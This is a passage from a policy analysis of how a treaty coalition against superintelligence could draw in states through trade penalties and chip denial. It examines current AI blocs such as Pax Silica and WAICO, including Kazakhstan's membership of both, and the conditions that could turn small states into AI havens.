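The founders' 30 percent share of trade is enough to bring in Group A, which raises the coalition's share to 40 percent. That brings in Group B, then C and D, until the coalition controls 90 percent. Group E still stays out, because its income from forbidden AI is more than all the trade it could lose. If the founders had started with 25 percent, nobody would have joined.

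In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, countries join in a cascade. With the EU and the United States as founders and a $53 carbon price, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Turkey and a group of Eurasian countries join in the first round, China in the fifth, and India and Australia in the sixth. Countries that trade heavily with the founders tend to join first, which then puts pressure on more distant ones.

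If founders make up 25 percent, Groups A and B would still gain by joining together, since that would bring the share to 50 percent, but neither would join alone. Barrett calls this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. Penalties on outsiders turn the decision to join into such a game, even though each state would still prefer that others bear the burden of the treaty's rules.

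An entry threshold helps states move together. Obligations and penalties begin only when enough governments have signed, so no state is bound by a coalition that is too small to be effective. The threshold does not create the incentive to join, though. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for rich countries, had an entry threshold but no penalty for staying out, and Barrett concludes that the threshold did little to change behaviour.

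A high threshold also gives late signatories bargaining power. To take effect, Kyoto needed ratification by countries with at least 55 percent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, and the treaty achieved less as a result.

The middle-power agreement's threshold, 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population, was set low enough that states could reach it without a superpower, and high enough that members would not provoke one while they were still too weak to put pressure on it. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's 2014 data, India and the EU, which then included Britain, together had about 28 percent of world output and 25 percent of world population. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico had 42 percent of output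 but only 15 percent of population. The population requirement therefore prevents a group of mainly rich countries from starting the agreement without a populous developing country.

Neither figure measures *s* directly. A coalition with a fifth of world output might buy most of Turkey's exports but very few of Mexico's, which go mainly to the United States. The Netherlands matters far more for chips than you would expect from its GDP, because of ASML. A better threshold for an AI agreement would combine output with a list of necessary suppliers.

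Even if members controlled 20 percent of an outsider's trade, that would not persuade the state in the first example, which needs 27 percent. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the EU, with about a quarter of world output, can start a universal club, but only at the modest price of $36. A middle-power coalition of similar size could plausibly persuade smaller countries to accept safety standards, but it would have to grow much larger before it could make a superpower give up superintelligence.

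### Would members pay to penalise outsiders?

A penalty changes a government's decision only if the government expects members to impose it. Punishing another state usually hurts the punisher too, and Barrett argues that more severe threats are less believable.

Nordhaus's tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. When a large importer sets a small tariff, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so they in effect pay part of the tax. In his model, a 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1 percent. Refusing to sell chips has no such advantage, since the seller loses the sale and its government collects no revenue.

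While AI chips are scarce, chip companies lose little by refusing to sell to non-signatories, because they can sell the same chips to someone else. A treaty that limited training in member states could end that scarcity. Chip companies would then have fewer customers at home and would be much more tempted to sell to a non-signatory willing to pay a high price.

The cost of refusing to supply chips would also fall unevenly across the coalition. Barrett describes a similar problem with a proposed Kyoto Protocol penalty that would have barred countries that broke their emission limits from trading permits. Excluding a large buyer would have lowered permit prices and hurt sellers, while excluding a large seller would have hurt buyers. If a coalition refused to supply a large chip buyer, other buyers would benefit from lower prices, while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose income.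 The coalition most needs the cooperation of these three states, so the other members may have to compensate them, for example by promising to buy a minimum number of chips.

An import ban on AI services should be easier to sustain, because it would protect members' own AI companies, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban protected members' industries. But customers in member states would pay more for AI, and they would object if the outsider's services were cheap and harmless.

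Ideally, members never have to impose the penalty. In 2003, after the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU threatened tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the EU acted. The threat was believable because taxing Florida citrus would have cost Europe very little. A coalition might do well to start with penalties that cost its members little and keep the more expensive ones for outsiders that are doing something dangerous.

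### What could members offer?

For most countries, the main benefit of joining is access to AI, through their own supervised chips and the shared computing clusters that MIRI proposes. Belfield would have the proposed international agency enforce safeguards while also promoting research and sharing its benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power.

Technical help and cost-sharing would matter most to small states, for which monitoring is a heavy expense. Suppose a small country has no plans to sell forbidden AI, gains $10 million a year from membership and would pay $20 million a year for monitoring. Without penalties, it would stay out. If richer members paid $15 million of the monitoring cost, it would gain $5 million a year by joining. Doing the same for 100 such countries would cost the richer members $1.5 billion a year.

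That is expensive by the standards of earlier treaties, but cheap compared with what AI companies spend on data centres. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, about 17 years after its creation.

For the state that earns $300 million from forbidden AI, the same $15 million would lower the threshold only from 0.27 to about 0.26. Cost-sharing is therefore a cheap way to bring in the many states that have no strong reason to stay out, but a state that profits from forbidden AI needs either a much larger payment or real pressure. Large payments might also lead other governments to announce plans to host forbidden AI just to be paid for abandoning them.

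Members also have to agree on how to divide the benefits. Nordhaus leaves payments between countries out of the model because they can make a coalition unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose a new split of 110, 110 and 80, and the third can then offer one of them more. Members could quarrel over access to computing clusters in the same way. A fixed formula would help, such as the UN scale of assessments, which determines what rich countries pay into the Montreal fund.

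Barrett doubts that payments can replace penalties. The Montreal fund gave poor countries a reason to cut emissions, but someone had to make sure that rich countries kept paying. If rich countries can stop paying without consequences, poor countries have little reason to rely on their promises.

### The fairness objection

Under MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would have votes on the Executive Council, at least at first. They also have most of the world's AI chips, while most other states have few or none. A government in Africa or South America could reasonably object that two countries created the danger, would write the rules, and would then punish anyone who refused to follow them.

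Barrett warns that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair climate treaty would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war. When Britain brought climate change before the UN Security Council in 2007, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted the issue to stay in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. The debate ended without a resolution or statement.

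The main reply is that a country with few chips gives up little. The draft's limits would mostly affect American and Chinese companies, which would have to stop their largest training runs, while a country with no large clusters would have almost nothing to shut down. The agreement would also protect that country from a superintelligence it could not have prevented alone. Nordhaus finds something similar for the climate, where every region prefers a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no club. Even regions that stay out and pay the tariff prefer it, because they benefit so much from other countries' cuts.

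That reply depends on governments agreeing about the danger. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in what the treaty protects. If superintelligence threatens everyone, every outsider is a free rider. But a government that doubts the threat will think the coalition is forcing it to pay for something it doesn't want. Technical help and cost-sharing make the demand to join fairer by reducing what such a government has to pay.

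Under MIRI's proposal, a small state that joined would have no say over the rules, which two other governments could tighten. The coalition's technical body could immediately change the training limit, the permitted cluster size or the list of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous, and only the Council could object. Leaving would also be difficult. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence, and it could still face Protective Actions if it later tried to build one.

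Having only two votes makes decisions faster, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let a majority of small states decide how much AI it may build. But the coalition could let other members vote on how to share computing power and technical help, and give them seats on the Council as more states join. The IAEA, which Belfield uses as a model, has a board of 35 countries, 22 of them elected by its general conference. A similar arrangement would make penalties easier to defend.

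### Where the comparison with climate change fails

A climate club can succeed even if some regions stay out. At a $50 carbon price and a 6 percent tariff, two of the 15 regions in Nordhaus's model don't join, and the club still produces gains of $228 billion a year. An AI coalition with the same membership could fail completely if one of the two missing regions were building superintelligence.

Nordhaus's model assumes that each extra ton of emissions does the same damage. He briefly considers a catastrophic threshold, a level of emissions beyond which damage is unlimited, and suggests that a coalition might then survive one country's departure but not several countries entering and leaving. An AI coalition might not survive the departure of even one country.

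The reward for staying out may also be far larger than under a climate agreement. In Nordhaus's example, the United States saves $8.2 billion a year by avoiding its share of emissions cuts, but a 4 percent tariff costs it $15.6 billion, about 0.1 percent of its output in 2011. If a government sees a 1 percent chance that superintelligence would double its country's income, the expected gain is 1 percent of income, ten times the loss from that tariff.

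Trade penalties also have a maximum, because members cannot take away more trade than a country has. In the joining condition, the most the example state can gain by joining is *b* + *L* − *c*, or $1.03 billion a year, even if members control all its trade. If it believes it has a 1 percent chance of building superintelligence, it will stay out whenever it expects the prize to be worth more than $103 billion a year.

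Denying chips to such a government can still affect it by reducing its chance of success. If a shortage of chips lowered that chance from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the prize would have to exceed $10 trillion a year before staying out was worthwhile.

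## What have the American and Chinese AI blocs shown so far?

No existing arrangement between governments limits how far anyone may develop AI. The United States and China have each gathered a group of partner countries since late 2025, but these groups are about who supplies AI and the materials it needs. They are evidence of how governments react when a large supplier attaches conditions to access, but not of whether treaty members would accept limits on their own AI companies or enforce them on anyone else.

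### The three-tier export rule of January 2025

The closest thing to a worldwide system of conditional access was an American rule that never fully took effect. In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups for purchases of advanced AI chips:

| Group | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
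| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Almost no limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies | A cap for each country of about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 through 2027 |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

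Countries in the second group could get more chips in two main ways. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to align its export controls, energy policy and technology security with Washington's. Companies could qualify for separate, larger quotas by meeting American security standards. A trusted company based in the second group could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, and a trusted company based in the first group could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any single country in the second. Orders below about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. The rule set out no clear route into the first group.

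This resembles Belfield's plan to sell chips on conditions, except that the conditions were meant to keep chips and advanced models away from China and had little to do with how safely a country developed AI.

Many governments in the second group objected. The group included 17 of the EU's 27 members, although the EU is a single market, and the European Commission complained on the day of the announcement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries facing caps would turn to China. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

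Since the caps were never enforced, nobody knows how many governments would have changed their policies to get a bigger quota. But the episode shows that a supplier can back down before the buyers do, at least when its own companies want the sales.

### What governs chip exports now

No system of national quotas has replaced the caps. An older licensing system still requires exporters to get the Commerce Department's permission to ship advanced chips to roughly 40 countries, including the Gulf monarchies and the Central Asian states. The remote-access rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for chips going to any large data centre that serves Chinese companies, wherever it is.

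Larger deals are negotiated. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. That maximum gave each company more computing power than the withdrawn rule's basic cap would have allowed its whole country over three years.

Individual licences give Washington more room to bargain than published quotas did, but they make the reward for an agreement less predictable. Under the withdrawn rule, a government could look up how many chips an agreement would let it buy. It now has to guess what officials will approve and whether the next administration will honour those approvals.

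### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It had 25 signatories by October 2026, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute. The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the EU. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is only an observer, as are Canada and Estonia, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). Azattyq Asia is the Russian-language Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

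Washington promises its partners a fair market and says it will try to give them access to American technology. Members can also take part in shared investment projects. In return, Washington wants them to join its export controls and depend less on China for minerals, chips and AI models. The framework is non-binding, according to a Reuters report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). In June 2026, 35 signatories joined a looser document, the AI Opportunity Statement, which committed them to little beyond a "common purpose" with the United States.

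A member that ignored the declaration would therefore break no legal obligation. The harshest penalty under the framework itself is losing membership and the projects that come with it. Washington's real power over these countries comes from export licences, which it controls whether or not they join.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO will be based there. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, most of Central Asia and a number of African and Latin American states.

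Beijing describes WAICO as a place to agree on common standards for safe and ethical AI and to narrow the technological gap between countries. President Xi Jinping has promoted China's open-weight models as an alternative for governments that can't afford or access the leading American systems. That offer may shrink, because Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's best models.

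WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica, since its members signed an agreement that creates an organisation. Their obligations are less clear. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) treated the content of Kazakhstan's commitments as an open question a month after the signing. China has not publicly told members to stay out of Pax Silica, and its embassy in Washington criticised the United States for asking countries to choose.

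The two groups have 53 participants between them, and only Kazakhstan has joined both. Most governments may already have felt they had to pick a side, or they may have joined the group of the superpower they were closer to anyway. No public evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan depends on oil for about half of its exports and wants AI to become an export industry too. It can't supply the technology itself. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first was delayed while the government waited for an American export licence.

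At a ceremony in Washington on 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed the AI Opportunity Statement there, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). That month his ministry also signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The planned site would have 100,000 Nvidia chips and $10 billion of investment.

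Three weeks later, Kazakhstan was among the founders of WAICO. At an AI conference in Shanghai the next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, before the UN Secretary-General.

Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Under its terms, governments committed to Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". Countries that joined Beijing's framework would be excluded from the American coalition. The passages Reuters published did not threaten those countries' chip licences.

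The State Department would not comment on the leak, and the Kazakh embassy did not respond. In late August, according to a local report cited by Azattyq Asia, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, Paul Kapur, visited Astana and raised concerns about Kazakhstan's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Tokayev came closest to a public answer soon afterwards, when he told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Kazakhstan's views on fair access to AI were in line with China's and called WAICO a significant step towards international coordination.

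Washington had not sent the letter by 7 September, and there has been no public sign since that it did. Kazakhstan has not announced that it is leaving either body. RUSI still counted it as a member of both in late October, and Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) still discussed its dual partnerships in the *Astana Times* in November.

Meanwhile, business with American companies continued. On 2 October, Firebird's local company and two Kazakh telecoms firms signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, and the minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. In September, the American consul general had told the same newspaper that relations had never been stronger.

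Kazakhstan learned in August that joining both blocs might have consequences, but it kept both memberships and no one has reported that it lost anything. This does not establish that American pressure failed, because Washington never publicly made the demand. Officials may have dropped the idea, postponed it or settled the matter in private.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Some members of Pax Silica went further in mid-November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply-chain security, and to combat unauthorised technology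 transfer.

The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Any pressure on outsiders would therefore have to come from later decisions by the working groups or individual governments. The signatories' plans include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it is unclear who will pay and who will monitor the results. The fund would be one fortieth of the investment planned at Ekibastuz alone. For a country that wants data centres, permission to buy chips matters far more than a share of that fund.

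Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did the EU or most other members of Pax Silica, so its absence doesn't show that Washington had shut it out. It may be an early sign of a different solution, in which the United States keeps a large outer group that countries can join freely and reserves sensitive cooperation for a smaller one.

In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's official *Science and Technology Daily* called the result an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. The blockade charge is premature because the declaration blocks nothing yet. The charge of exclusivity is harder to deny, and a coalition formed to prevent superintelligence would face it too if it looked like a way to preserve its founders' lead.

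### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Despite the name, the talks could be about any kind of AI, because the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

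Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the San Francisco signing. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but not how to define it. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that pledge will work.

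None of the reported results limits training or chips, or commits the two countries to do anything about other states. The American rule on remote access, which is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, took effect on the day of the summit. A regular channel would still be useful, because a joint coalition would have to start with some agreement on what counts as dangerous. MIRI's draft goes far beyond minimum guardrails: it would require the two governments to approve training runs together and to give each other a veto over sales of chipmaking machines.

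### How a rival supplier weakens exclusion

A rival supplier is a state outside a coalition that can sell other non-members what the coalition withholds. In the joining condition, rival suppliers reduce the share of trade that members control. Kazakhstan's position shows that they also change how a country can bargain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American technology and investment alone are worth $500 million a year to a country, the Chinese offer is worth $400 million, and the two together are worth $700 million because they partly overlap. If China offered nothing, being excluded by Washington would cost the country $500 million a year. If the country had both, it would lose only $300 million, because it would still have the Chinese offer.

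Giving up the Chinese offer would cost the country $200 million, so it would still obey a firm American ultimatum. But Beijing could reverse that choice by adding a little over $100 million to its offer, and Washington would then have to improve its own. The country does best by putting off the choice for as long as possible while both sides raise their bids. Astana's silence about the draft letter, followed by warm words for both capitals, is consistent with this strategy.

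An ultimatum also has to be believable, and excluding Kazakhstan would hurt the United States. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium American nuclear power companies received, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. It also produces copper, titanium and beryllium, and a mining company there plans to produce gallium, which is used in some chips. The United States wants these minerals partly because China, which mines nearly 70 percent of the world's rare earths, has used its control of critical minerals as a weapon in the trade war. Most small countries have nothing comparable to offer and would find it much harder to stay in both blocs.

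Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, expects American pressure to fail. In The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), he argues that the Americans are moving away from open models while China offers them without restrictions, and that countries with joint mining projects usually negotiate instead of threatening each other. The first argument is shaky because China may restrict its best models too, and the developers of the two main Kazakh-language models started from weights published by the American company Meta. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, gives a better reason for doubt. China is a large neighbour whose influence in the region has grown for three decades, and he thinks that on some questions Astana would not choose Washington over Beijing.

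Both forecasts leave out how uneven the two offers are. Gloria Shkurti Özdemir points out in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026) that the two groups draw their members "from different levels of the same supply chain". China can replace American AI models fairly well, since anyone can download its open weights, but it can't yet replace American chips on a large scale. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 Nvidia chips of average 2026 power would match the computing power of about 390,000 H100s, or more than two fifths of what Huawei was expected to make that year. Beijing could hardly give that much to one country while its own companies are short of chips.

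Exclusion from Pax Silica is thus a weak threat. Refusing to supply the chips for Ekibastuz would be a strong one, but Washington has not publicly threatened that. If it did, Kazakhstan would have to weigh its largest AI project against WAICO, which has so far given it mainly influence and goodwill in Beijing. It might well leave, or reduce its role until the Americans were satisfied. The case is therefore little evidence against chip denial, which most of the treaty designs rely on.

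### Coalitions with and without the superpowers

A coalition led by the United States and China, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would remove the rival supplier. If the country in the example stayed out, it would lose both offers at once, which would cost it $700 million a year instead of $300 million. It would also have no other supplier bidding against Washington. Small states that now profit from the rivalry would lose that advantage even if they joined, which gives them a reason to dislike such a treaty whatever their views on AI.

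The rivalry between the United States and China could return inside the coalition. Each founder would have friendly countries it wanted to reward, and each might suspect the other of quietly supplying its own friends. The draft's chip tracking would help, because each could check whether the other's sales to friendly outsiders had gone through the agreed procedure.

Belfield's plan needs less agreement. It relies on five supplier countries, most of which Pax Silica already brings together. The United States, Japan and South Korea are members, the Netherlands belongs to the EU, and Taiwan is an observer. These governments meet regularly, and Washington already wants them to coordinate export controls. But they cooperate to compete with China. If they also demanded safety standards, an outsider could reasonably wonder whether a refusal to sell it chips was meant to improve safety or to compete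 with China, and China would have a strong reason to help that outsider as far as its own chip supply allowed.

Members of the middle-power agreement would face two rival suppliers. The agreement could start sooner, since it needs neither superpower's consent. Some of its likely members also control technology that both superpowers need, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. Together, these members could seriously damage either superpower's AI industry.

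The main difficulty would be holding the coalition together. India and the EU, which could meet the entry threshold by themselves, are in Pax Silica, as are Japan, South Korea and Australia. Brazil and Indonesia have joined WAICO. Either superpower could offer a wavering state chips or investment to stay out, and the coalition would have little advanced AI of its own to offer instead. The coalition would also ask more of states than the State Department did in its draft letter. Kazakhstan, which has avoided choosing between two suppliers, would have to restrict its AI trade with both.

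## What would a small state need to become an AI haven?

Kazakhstan had uranium to bargain with, but a small country with nothing comparable could still profit from an AI agreement by letting companies do on its territory what members forbid. It would be a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that attracts business by permitting what others prohibit or by not enforcing a rule.

The requirements would depend on what the state offers. A host has large data centres on its territory, usually owned by foreign companies. A transit state imports chips and resells them to buyers the suppliers would refuse. A legal haven offers only permissive laws, which let AI companies register, keep and publish models there, and obtain residence for their researchers. No agreement forbids any of this work yet, so none of the countries named below is a haven, though each already meets some of the conditions.

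### Malaysia, Singapore and Estonia

Malaysia has quickly become a host. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) reports that in October 2023 it had one cloud region with AI chips, of a type from 2017. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres that a cloud company runs in one area. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that have announced or opened regions there. Malaysia benefited from being next to Singapore, which is short of land and power and stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Developers built across the border in Johor instead.

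Hosting AI hardware gives a government some control over AI even if it has no AI companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state with the hardware on its territory is better placed to impose its rules than a state that has to enforce them abroad. A haven could use the same power to keep inspectors out.

A transit state needs a busy port, a large legitimate trade in electronics, and companies that buy on behalf of customers elsewhere. Singapore has all three. Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of its revenue in the 2025 financial year, but that goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is an ordinary business practice but makes the billing country a poor guide to where the chips are.

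A few diverted chips are hard to notice in trade on this scale. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 1,000 H100s would cost $31 million. That is about 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records that Juniewicz describes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

But a transit state must first be able to buy the chips, and an outsider can't if members refuse to sell to non-members. The most likely transit state is therefore a member with weak customs controls, or an outsider that has won an exemption, as India did in the nuclear trade.

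A small state would need the least to become a legal haven. Since 2014, Estonia has let foreigners register and run companies online without living there. Estonia has to apply the EU's AI Act, but a country outside the EU could copy its registration system without adopting the Act. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard disks, so storing and publishing them takes no AI chips.

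Permissive law is already common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with some influence over AI but no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions it found were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluates AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Most of these governments could become legal havens by doing nothing while others passed stricter laws. Kenya and Nigeria, however, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

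The income could matter a great deal to a very small government. Anguilla, a British territory with about 16,000 people, earned about $32 million in 2023 from registering web addresses that end in ".ai", the domain it owns. That was more than a fifth of its government's revenue. A company register for AI developers might earn a similar amount without the territory hosting any data centres.

A state can have AI companies without having the hardware, and vice versa. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies held one position, while four were on Vietnam's territory, including the packaging and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection by itself gives a government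 control.

A hundred AI companies that moved to a legal haven would still need computing power. They could rent it from a host, or from a member state under the coalition's supervision. If the coalition could keep every outsider from becoming a large host, legal havens would be much less useful to anyone who wanted to train a large model.

### Where AI computing is located

The best public evidence on which countries have AI chips comes from Oxford researchers who used cloud companies' websites to record the types of chip available to rent in each region. Lehdonvirta and colleagues covered six companies in October 2023. A later study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), covered nine companies that together have about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the later study's main figures.

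| | October 2023 | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with such regions | 30 | 33 |
| – with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| – with chips suited only to running models | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with training chips the "Compute North", those with only weaker chips the "Compute South", and the rest the "Compute Desert". Most countries are in the last group. In the later study, Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in a public cloud, and South Africa the only one in Africa. More than 150 countries have virtually none of the computing power needed to train modern models, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries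 are almost entirely excluded*.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out that the method shows whether a type of chip is available in a place but not how many there are. A region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with 50,000. The method also leaves out government supercomputers and clusters that companies keep for their own use. China had more regions than the United States in 2023, but Epoch AI's figures, based on customs records, give the United States about seven times as much of the computing power delivered since 2022.

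Even large, rich economies have little AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, played only marginal roles in AI clusters in May 2025. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that early demand was in America and that economies of scale kept the best chips there. A haven would have to overcome the same disadvantages, unless a ban elsewhere sent it customers with no alternative.

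The set of countries that host AI chips can change fast, however. In 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found none of the AI chips they were looking for in the United Arab Emirates' three cloud regions. Two years later, the US government allowed one Emirati company to buy more computing power than 50,000 H100s provide. Other governments are trying to follow. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted more government-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. A coalition formed in 2030 could face many more host countries than one formed today.

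### The companies that run the data centres

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between states that have AI chips on their territory, states whose companies own the data centres, and states whose companies make the chips. A host state usually belongs only to the first group. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips in their study, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of those regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 abroad.

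*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies were the operators of only 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a reported use in AI, those with American operators made up 56 percent of the investment, and those with operators from the host country made up 19 percent. These estimates are rough because the data include only projects announced by 2024, investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, and a quarter of the AI investment had no identifiable operator.

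An operator's nationality matters because international law generally lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. The US government could order an American cloud company to identify its customers in a non-signatory state, report large training runs, or close its data centre there. Such orders would affect chips already in the country, which an export ban cannot do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so orders to these five companies would cover most of it.

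The host could respond by seizing the data centre. Russia did something similar in 2022, when sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back their aircraft. The government let Russian airlines keep and re-register about 400 of them, and many kept flying without official spare parts. A host that seized a data centre would still have working chips, but it would lose the operator's engineers and software updates, and probably its chance of attracting another foreign investor. A government that wanted rental income would have little to gain, but one that wanted to train its own model might think it worthwhile.

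### What a coalition could cut off, and how fast

A haven depends on several things that others control. The times below are rough estimates for a coalition that includes the main chip suppliers.

| Input | Who controls it | How quickly members could cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Supplier states and chip companies | New sales within days; the existing stock shrinks over years |
| Electricity | The haven, and whoever sells it fuel and equipment | Equipment within weeks; power from its own fuel, sun or rivers not at all |
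| Skilled people | The people themselves, their employers and their home governments | Foreign companies' staff within weeks; researchers who have settled there, perhaps never |
| Capital | Banks, cloud companies and wealthy governments | Foreign loans within days; the haven's own savings only if members hold them |
| Paying customers | The governments of the countries where they live or work | Large companies within months; private users only partly |
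| Protection from a stronger state | An ally or patron | Only when the patron joins or gives way |

The new American rule on remote access gives an idea of how quickly the US can impose controls. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported on the rule three days before it took effect, though data centres that already had Chinese customers got a three-month grace period. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) names Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as countries facing tighter restrictions.

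Electricity is the easiest input for a haven to provide for itself, at least on a small scale. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts, less than many large hospitals use. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as the whole of Barbados uses at its peak. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how soon a country can connect a data centre to power matters more to investors than energy prices or tax breaks. A small state with a weak grid would be a poor place for a large site even if it charged no tax.

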